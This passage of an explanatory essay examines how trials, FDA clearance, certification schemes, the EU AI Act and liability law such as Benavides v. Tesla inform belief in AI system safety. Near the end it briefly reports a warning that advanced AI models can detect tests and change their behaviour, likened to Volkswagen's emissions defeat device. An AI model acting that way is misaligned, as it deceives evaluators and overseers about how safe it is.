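The tool may still prevent treatment failures, since the trial's best estimate was five fewer per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 22,000 patients, more than twice as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%. The true number is higher because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The model cost about four cents per patient, so if it does prevent five failures per 1,000, each prevented failure costs about $8 in model fees. The researchers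 found no sign of harm. A clinic with few doctors could reasonably use such a tool while collecting more evidence, as long as it didn't treat better notes as proof of healthier patients.

### Strong evidence on breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial offers much stronger evidence for AI in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI first scored the scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

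AI-supported mammography screening reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and their colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the clear result. The screening missed many of these cancers.

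There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, but it comes from only about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial formally concluded that the AI system is no worse than double reading by this measure, which is a good result for a system that needs much less of radiologists' time.

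Finding more cancers is an advantage only if finding them early helps. Double reading caught 73.8% of cancers, according to epocrates, so it must have found about 260 in its group. A 29% increase would be roughly 75 more, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings (interval cancers). Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may have been dangerous tumours that the AI system caught one screening round early, and others may have been harmless ones that led to unnecessary treatment. There were also fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, but those numbers are even smaller.

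Health services have reasons to adopt the system soon. Many are short of radiologists, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers thought the results could justify using AI in screening programmes because of this shortage. If the reduction in interval cancers is real, a country that screens a million women a year would have about 210 fewer for each year it used the system. Each year of delay would also take up radiologists' time that could go to patients waiting for other scans.

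The results also call for caution because they come from one trial of one product in one country. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results. In 2025 Britain announced its own trial with nearly 700,000 women. The sepsis model shows how much performance can vary between hospitals. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a system that mostly removes the second reading would save little work.

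A health service can answer some of these doubts without waiting for another large trial. It could run the AI on past scans from its own clinics and check whether women who later developed cancer were given high scores. If the results matched Sweden's, it could start using the AI in a few clinics. Keeping double reading everywhere until someone shows that AI reduces deaths would be much harder to justify, because that could take many years and the Swedish women did at least as well with AI.

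### What FDA clearance shows

In the United States, nearly all AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to convince the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, meaning it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out that this doesn't require testing on patients in advance. A maker can often rely on laboratory tests and stored scans. The older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with an even older one.

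Clearance is some evidence that a device does what its maker says, but weak evidence that patients will be better off. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). Shroff's *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (2026) reports that researchers had tested just three devices for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. More than three quarters of the devices are for radiology, where only 0.3% had registered trials.

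A device may be ready without such a trial. Software that measures tumour size, for instance, may need only a comparison with careful measurements by hand. But for a device that tells doctors whom to treat first, the Kenyan trial shows that one can infer little about how patients will fare from better decisions on paper.

Recalls are another sign of how well clearance works. Makers had recalled 60 of the 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

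Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial. The same is true of AI devices that have not been recalled, so this alone is little evidence that a lack of trials leads to recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) provides better evidence. Among 903 devices, those with no information about supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Testing may have prevented faults in the other devices, or more careful companies may both test more and make better products. A low recall rate is also limited reassurance, because a company can recall a device only after someone notices a fault.

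The FDA has been making it easier for companies to change their software. Under guidance it finalised at the end of 2024, a company can submit a plan that describes future updates to an AI device and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. This lets patients benefit from improvements sooner, but the safety of each update depends on whether the planned tests would catch a fault. Tests that used only complete records, for example, would miss a mistake in how an update to the triage program handled missing blood-pressure readings.

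American law exempts certain programs that support clinicians' decisions from needing clearance, provided that they don't analyse medical images and that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption to cover some programs that give a single recommendation, where only one is clinically appropriate. Reviewing the reasons for a recommendation can help a doctor catch a mistake in it, but it would not have revealed to doctors in Michigan that the sepsis model was missing two thirds of cases, because a missed case produces no alert to review.

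Hospitals can best find such failures because they hold the records of what happened to patients. According to epocrates, Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that each hospital keep a list of approved AI tools, test them against local standards and track their results. They also want the FDA to require evidence in stages: tests on representative past data before clearance, studies of the tool in use around the time of clearance, and large trials of patient outcomes afterwards. Requiring evidence in stages would delay useful tools less than requiring outcome trials before clearance. It would work only if the FDA withdrew tools whose makers never completed the later stages. Small hospitals would also need help with the local testing.

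## When does certification make belief more accurate?

Certification lets people rely on a system they can't check themselves. A certifier examines the system, or the maker vouches for it under threat of penalties, and buyers see a label. The label makes buyers' beliefs more accurate only if it is harder to get for an unsafe system than for a safe one. The difference is often small, because the maker chooses and pays the certifier, or because the certifier checks something other than what buyers care about.

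### How careful developers lose the market

Suppose a safe triage program is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs its vendor $80,000 to provide, while an unsafe one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. Hospitals know that half of the programs on sale are safe, but not which half, so they will pay at most the average value of $70,000. Vendors of safe programs would lose at least $10,000 on each sale, so they leave the market. Only unsafe programs remain, and hospitals will then pay no more than $40,000. Hospitals go without safe programs even though each would be worth $20,000 a year more than it costs to provide.

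The economist George Akerlof described this process in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. At the start, hospitals are right about the average program, but they doubt the safe programs too much and the unsafe ones too little.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI. A developer that pays for safety teams and testing can't charge more for its product if careless rivals make the same claims in their marketing. Investors also have trouble telling careful developers from careless ones. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because a firm that documents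 its system's weaknesses, unlike a rival that keeps quiet, gives useful material to competitors and to lawyers who might sue it.

In Akerlof's model of the used-car market, sellers know which of their cars are bad. AI developers often don't know how safe their systems are, so a certifier may have to discover something that even the developer doesn't know.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained when a signal can separate good from bad. Employers can infer from a degree that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find the degree easier to get. In the triage market, a trusted certificate would raise the price of a program from $40,000 to $100,000. A safe vendor could spend up to $20,000 to get one without losing money. An unsafe vendor would gain $60,000 from having one, so to deter it, the certificate has to cost it more than that,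 counting failed tests and the risk of punishment for cheating.

Only unsafe vendors could afford a flat fee of $25,000, which is the opposite of what hospitals want. An expensive certificate is therefore not necessarily informative. But if the certificate cost safe vendors $5,000 and unsafe ones more than $60,000, even a vendor that cared only about profit would make its program safe, because it would then earn $15,000 per hospital, compared with $10,000 for selling an unsafe program without a certificate.

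### What a pass is worth

Suppose half of all systems are safe and a certifier passes 95% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system with a certificate is safe:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.475/0.625 = 76%.

A more lenient certifier might pass 70% of unsafe systems and issue a label that looks the same.

| | Strict certifier | Lenient certifier |
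|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that a system is safe if it passes | 76% | 58% |
| Chance that a system is safe if it fails | 7% | 14% |

The lenient certifier's label raises the chance that a system is safe only from 50% to 58%. The label is even weaker evidence of safety if developers can choose their certifier, because unsafe systems are much more likely to pass with the lenient one, while safe systems have the same chance with either. If all the unsafe systems and half of the safe ones go to the lenient certifier, a system that passes there has only a 40% chance of being safe, compared with 50% for a system picked at random.

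Retakes weaken even a strict test. If developers can try three times and the results are independent, 66% of unsafe systems will pass, and the chance that a system that passes is safe will fall from 76% to 60%. A public record of failed attempts would prevent this.

Buyers also need to know how common safe systems are. If only one system in ten is safe, a system that passes the strict certifier has a 26% chance of being safe. Someone has to recheck the systems that passed to learn how many unsafe ones get through.

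### Auditors who work for the firms they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported a two-year experiment on this system involving 473 plants.

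About half the plants continued as before. For the rest, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat a random selection of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. If 41% of plants met the limit and 93% had a clean report, a plant with a clean report had at most a 44% chance of complying. That is barely above the 41% rate for all plants, so the audit gave the regulator almost no information.

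The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If that applied equally to particulates, a clean report would mean roughly an 80% chance that a plant complied. The plants' average emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

This is unusually good evidence about certification, because the researchers assigned the reforms at random and measured actual pollution as well as what auditors reported. But they introduced the reforms together, so the main results can't show how much each one contributed. Repeating a smokestack reading is also easier than measuring how often a triage program misses emergencies. A certifier of AI systems could still copy the design, for example by having a second team retest one system in five without telling the first team which ones.

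### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft makers to do certification work on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

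During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

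The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had also failed to pass on a warning. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the authorised employees knew about the test, but none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

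Boeing had a strong financial reason to treat MCAS as a minor feature. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, and drawing attention to a powerful new system could have led the FAA to require that training.

The 737 MAX exposed problems in the FAA's own decisions as well as in its delegation of certification work to Boeing. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Delegation also has an advantage, because a manufacturer's engineers know the design best. American passenger airlines went more than nine years without a fatal accident, from 2009 to 2018, while the FAA was delegating much of its certification work. Delegation seems most dangerous when a feature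 is new and the company badly wants a particular answer about it.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires aircraft makers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must now individually approve the makers' employees who act on its behalf, and it must check a maker's assumptions about how pilots will respond before delegating findings on critical design features. An expert panel requested by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with these employees, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

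A month before that report, a panel had blown out of a MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it, a fault in manufacturing rather than design. The FAA had withdrawn Boeing's authority to issue the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

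### The Cybercab's missing brake pedal

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet standards set by NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, which investigates when a car appears not to meet them. Self-certification can still be informative if the regulator is likely to catch a false certificate and the maker would lose more from being caught than it gained from the false certificate.

Tesla is testing the limits of this system with its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that the vehicle met every applicable standard and began offering rides in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency wants to know how much the certification depends on the company's decision that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

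Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, points out that one of those standards requires a car to have brakes that work "by means of a foot control". On September 10, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reports that Tesla faces penalties of up to $139 million if it doesn't answer fully and truthfully. The law prohibits a maker from issuing a certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers do not cover a car that never has one.

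Tesla answered after NHTSA extended the deadline to October 30, but marked the whole file confidential. The answers may still be good. NHTSA can read them and form a warranted belief, but everyone else has to wait for its verdict.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tried the same approach in 2022, when it self-certified a vehicle that has no human controls. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), NHTSA investigated, and Zoox agreed to seek an exemption after a standoff of about two years. Just Auto reported that NHTSA granted the exemption in 2025 and closed its investigation. NHTSA also required Zoox to remove or cover its claims that the vehicles met the standards.

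In July 2026 NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards for commercial service, on the basis that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied. Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and it must report problems such as crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA will also issue operating authorisations, which it can expand as the technology matures. Tesla's route has no limit on the number of vehicles, which matters because Tesla plans to build millions of Cybercabs.

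| | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for commercial service | Tesla's own certificate | An exemption from NHTSA |
| Limit on numbers | None, if the certificate stands | 2,500 a year for two years |
| NHTSA's review | Began after the launch | Came before commercial service |
| Federal performance standard for the driving software | None | None |

The last row matters most for safety. In its decision on Zoox, NHTSA said there are "no performance requirements" for software that replaces a human driver. It also said it had no authority to require greater safety when deciding on an exemption, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). The agency can ask whether a vehicle stops as quickly as one with a brake pedal, but the answer doesn't show whether the software will notice a child in the road. Whether a Cybercab meets the brake rule, or even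 every standard, therefore doesn't establish how well it drives.

In an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that Zoox's equipment exceeded the equivalent requirements, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would operate appropriately. The conditions on the exemption let NHTSA look for problems with the driving after deployment.

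Tesla reasonably argues that a brake pedal is no use in a car without a driver. NHTSA seems to agree in principle, since it has proposed removing the pedal requirement for vehicles that only drive themselves (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Keeping a safe car off the road over a useless pedal would be a serious mistake. But if makers can decide which rules apply to them, a certificate shows only that the maker is satisfied with its own reading of the law.

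The useful reform would be a standard for how well the software drives. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first such standard. The law requires these standards to be objective, and it is much easier to write an objective standard for stopping distance than for judgement at a busy junction.

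### Which systems Europe lets developers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to carry out a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. They have to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the developer does this assessment itself. Other systems have to go to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

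The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In 2026 the EU institutions agreed to postpone them, mainly because the technical standards that developers need were late.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, policing or border control | The developer | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
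| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it fully applies recognised European standards; otherwise a notified body | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices | A notified body, as part of the product's assessment | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The triage program could fall into two of these groups. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the uses that developers assess themselves. But software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually also counts as a medical device, and a notified body would then normally have to assess it under European device law. A system that screens job applicants gets no such outside check, even though it could wrongly reject thousands of people.

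Self-assessment can make a developer look for problems it would otherwise have missed, and it leaves documents for authorities to inspect. But it gives buyers little help telling careful developers from careless ones, because both can declare that they comply. As with American cars, its value depends largely on how often authorities check declarations and what they do about false ones.

Using a notified body doesn't guarantee an independent check, because the maker usually chooses and pays it, as the plants in Gujarat did. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The company knew when auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. European law now requires notified bodies to visit device makers unannounced at least once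 every five years.

Without the postponement, notified bodies might have reached inconsistent verdicts and blocked good systems for poor reasons, because the standards weren't finished. But people who face automated decisions about jobs or credit will wait another 16 months for protections they were due under the Act.

### Certifying a neural network for an aircraft

European and American aviation regulators are trying to adapt their usual methods to machine learning. For ordinary aircraft software, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A neural network's ability to recognise a runway comes from millions of numbers it learned from examples, rather than from any particular line of code. Developers of ordinary software also commonly check that their tests have run every part of the code, but a single image can run nearly all of a network's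 code without showing how the network will handle the next image.

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers have to define the operating domain, show that the training data represent it, and test whether the system's performance carries over to new data. The guidance covers only systems that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications based on this work. The FAA's 2024 roadmap also starts with systems that no longer learn in use.

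These requirements limit a certificate to conditions that the training data represent, and a fixed network stays as it was when the certifier examined it.

Another approach is to limit what the network can do. A simpler program, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods, monitors its output and takes over if the aircraft leaves a safe path. The certifier then needs less evidence about the network, but more about whether the monitor can detect danger in time. If the network and the monitor use the same camera, fog could cause errors in both at once.

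Aviation regulators do little harm by moving slowly, because airliners are already very safe without machine learning and even a perfect system could save few additional lives. The same caution would do far more harm on the roads, where a much safer automated driver could prevent thousands of deaths a year.

### Certificates based on outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose that certifiers look at what happens to people after deployment. They compared ten existing instruments, including the AI Act and a widely used standard for managing AI, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves, so a company can follow every required procedure and still sell a useless system.

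Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent certifiers to award several levels of certificate. The lowest would rely mainly on evidence that responsible developers already collect, such as test results and incident records. Each higher level would require stronger evidence of good outcomes. They cite a Connecticut law signed in June 2026 as early evidence that lawmakers see a need for this. The law creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess AI systems.

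The Digital Trust Council published the proposal, and one of its authors is affiliated with the council. Papakonstantinou and colleagues do not state whether the council certifies AI systems or plans to. If it does, it would profit from the demand they want to create. Their case for certification should be judged on its evidence, which is mostly comparisons with other industries and includes no trial of outcome-based certificates.

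The medical examples support their central point, because hospitals could learn little about how patients would fare from either Epic's own score for its sepsis model or FDA clearance. A certificate based on patients' outcomes would come much closer to what a hospital wants to know.

But good evidence on outcomes is slow and expensive to collect, as the Kenyan trial showed, and evidence on rare disasters takes even longer. Before a first release there are no outcomes to examine, so a certifier has to rely on tests and on the developer's safety case. Higher certificates could then depend on what happens during a limited rollout.

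One of the proposal's models is LEED, an American scheme that certifies green buildings at four levels. Builders earn points in different categories, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In a safety certificate, it would be dangerous to let good documentation make up for a high risk to pedestrians. A label can also fail to reflect outcomes. In 2013 the physicist John Scofield compared 21 LEED-certified office buildings in New York with hundreds of others and found that, as a group, the certified buildings used no less energy.

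Certificates also go out of date. Suppose a pass means a 76% chance that a system is safe, and each later update has a 5% chance of making a safe system unsafe. After ten updates, the chance that it is safe has fallen to 46%, but the label hasn't changed. Under the AI Act, a substantial change requires a new assessment, and a notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. Many AI products change every few weeks, so an expiry date alone can't keep a certificate accurate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call for continuing checks on deployed systems, which would help if certifiers could suspend a label quickly.

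Companies can also build products to pass the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, which is a good reason to judge systems by what they do in use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced AI models, too, can increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour.

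Providers can also game outcome measures by choosing easier cases. When New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgery patients, hospitals and surgeons had a reason to avoid the sickest patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues concluded in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that they did so, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. A vendor that wanted a good outcome certificate for its triage program might likewise sell it only to hospitals with young, healthy patients. Certifiers can adjust only for the differences between patients that they can measure.

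Certification can favour large, established companies, because a small firm pays about as much for it as a large one. An assessment that costs $2 million a year adds $1,000 per hospital for a vendor with 2,000 hospitals, but $20,000 for a vendor with 100, which was the whole margin on a safe program in the earlier example. Established firms also have an advantage in collecting outcome evidence, because they already have customers to collect it from. The proposal's cheap entry level would help newcomers, as long as buyers did not treat anything below the top level as unsafe.

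Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that certificates will not change much if buyers care more about price and convenience. They want certificates to count in procurement rules and in the decisions of insurers and investors. SOC 2, an American standard for auditing how companies protect customer data, spread this way after large buyers began to demand it from their suppliers. Buyers who demand a certificate increase its influence whether or not it is reliable. A hospital that accepts only certified programs could buy an unsafe one from a vendor that found a lenient certifier and reject a safe one from a vendor that couldn't afford the fee.

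## Who pays when a system was believed safer than it was?

When a system that people thought was safe injures someone, a court can make its maker pay. The injured person's legal claim can take a few forms, each of which depends on a different belief: what the maker should have known, what ordinary buyers expected, what users understood about the danger, or what the advertising led people to think. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, which involved nearly all of these, an American jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million for a crash that the driver admitted he could have prevented.

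### Whose belief matters

Suppose the triage program's vendor releases the update that misses four emergencies per thousand, and a patient dies in the waiting room. The family could sue the vendor on several grounds, but on any of them they would have to show that the vendor's failing contributed to the death.

| Claim | What the family has to show | Whose belief counts |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The vendor took less care than a reasonable company would have | What a reasonable vendor would have known |
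| Design defect | The program was unreasonably dangerous, however careful the vendor was | By one test, what ordinary users expected; by another, nobody's |
| Failure to warn | The vendor gave no adequate warning of a danger that wasn't obvious | What users knew or could see for themselves |
| Misleading claims | The vendor said something false, and usually that the injured person relied on it | What the vendor led that person to believe |

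An honest mistake can still be negligent. American courts often treat a company as careless for skipping a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a $50,000 test on incomplete records would have caught the fault, and the vendor had reason to put the chance of such a fault at 1%. The fault would cause the hospital to miss 150 more emergencies a year. If each does $100,000 of harm, the test would prevent an expected $150,000 of harm, so skipping it was careless even though the vendor was 99% sure the update was fine.

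A vendor is strictly liable for a design defect, so having taken care is no defence. Florida courts use two tests for such a defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous.

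### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered within the lane and controlled the speed, but the driver was supposed to watch the road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes what happened in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 150 feet away and could no longer have stopped. The car hit the Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides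 Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for ignoring prompts to pay attention. He often got around the lockouts by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. Autopilot had locked him out once on the trip that ended in the crash.

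The driver knew that the car wasn't self-driving and that he was responsible for driving it, including obeying stop signs. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and was wrongly confident that it would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car if he failed to.

### What the judge let the jury decide

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot. Under Florida law, the injured person must have relied on the false statement, and neither Benavides nor Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said. Their lawyers argued that McGee's reliance should be enough, but Bloom disagreed. This rule seriously limits misrepresentation claims by bystanders hurt by a system, since they are the least likely to have read its advertising.

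Bloom let the claims of design defect and failure to warn go to trial. The outcome on warnings depended on how the danger was described. Tesla said everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which a reasonable person might not find obvious. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. His statement counted even though there was no evidence that McGee had heard it, because the test is whether a reasonable person would have found the danger obvious.

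Tesla's owner's manual warned drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, and never to depend on the car to brake for them. McGee hadn't read it, which would normally defeat the claim. But an expert for the victims said the manual was hard to access on the car's touchscreen, and Bloom left the jury to decide whether that was Tesla's fault. The messages that drivers did see, which Bloom considered instructions rather than warnings, told them to keep their hands on the wheel but didn't mention injury or death.

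Bloom also allowed the jury to consider punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. In Florida, these depend on what the maker actually knew, and in a defective-car case they require a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. One of the victims' experts said Tesla could have done this, but Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on roads like Card Sound Road. A few months before Bloom's ruling, a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. Bloom said that court had not seen such evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed.

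### The verdict and the appeal

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which $59 million was for Benavides' parents, according to Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed $42.6 million for its share, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims. Insurance Journal reports that this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, and that Bloom upheld it in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

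Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber and three other trade associations, one of which represents insurers, support Tesla in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that a court must judge a 2019 car by 2019 standards. The victims said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The associations reply that these features were not standard, that ordinary buyers didn't expect them, and that braking for more hazards would have caused more false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. They also say that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

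The reply about braking is persuasive, but the one about unsuitable roads is much weaker. The victims' lawyers pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked only on the roads it was designed for, and two years before the crash the NTSB had told Tesla to add a similar restriction. Such a restriction could be a reasonable precaution even if it was uncommon.

Causation is the most vulnerable part of the verdict. The victims' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even if Autopilot had been unavailable, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. But they argued that Autopilot makes drivers complacent, so he would probably have been paying more attention without it. That fits the research on automation bias, though one of the experts admitted she had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than others do. Tesla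 only had to be a substantial cause of the crash, and assigning it 33% of the fault is a defensible way for a jury to express doubt about causation.

The punitive damages look less secure. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that Florida allows no punitive damages against a company that followed industry standards, worked to reduce the risk and was less to blame than someone else. According to Electrek (2026), Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, and Tesla says a pre-trial agreement sets the same limit. The victims' lawyers have said the agreed multiple applies to the full $129 million, in which case the award is already within the limit.

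| If the appeals court | Tesla would pay |
|---|---|
| Upholds the award | $242.6 million |
| Limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $170.3 million |
| Limits them to the same amount as that share, as the Washington Legal Foundation proposes | $85.1 million |
| Removes them | $42.6 million |
| Overturns the verdict | Nothing |

The trade associations warn that awards this large will discourage companies from adding features that save lives. The concern has some merit, because a maker pays for the crashes its system contributes to but isn't paid for those it prevents. If a feature prevents ten deaths and contributes to one, a $243 million verdict for the one could still lead the maker to drop the feature. The argument would be stronger if anyone had shown that Autopilot prevents deaths, but Tesla's published crash data can't show that.

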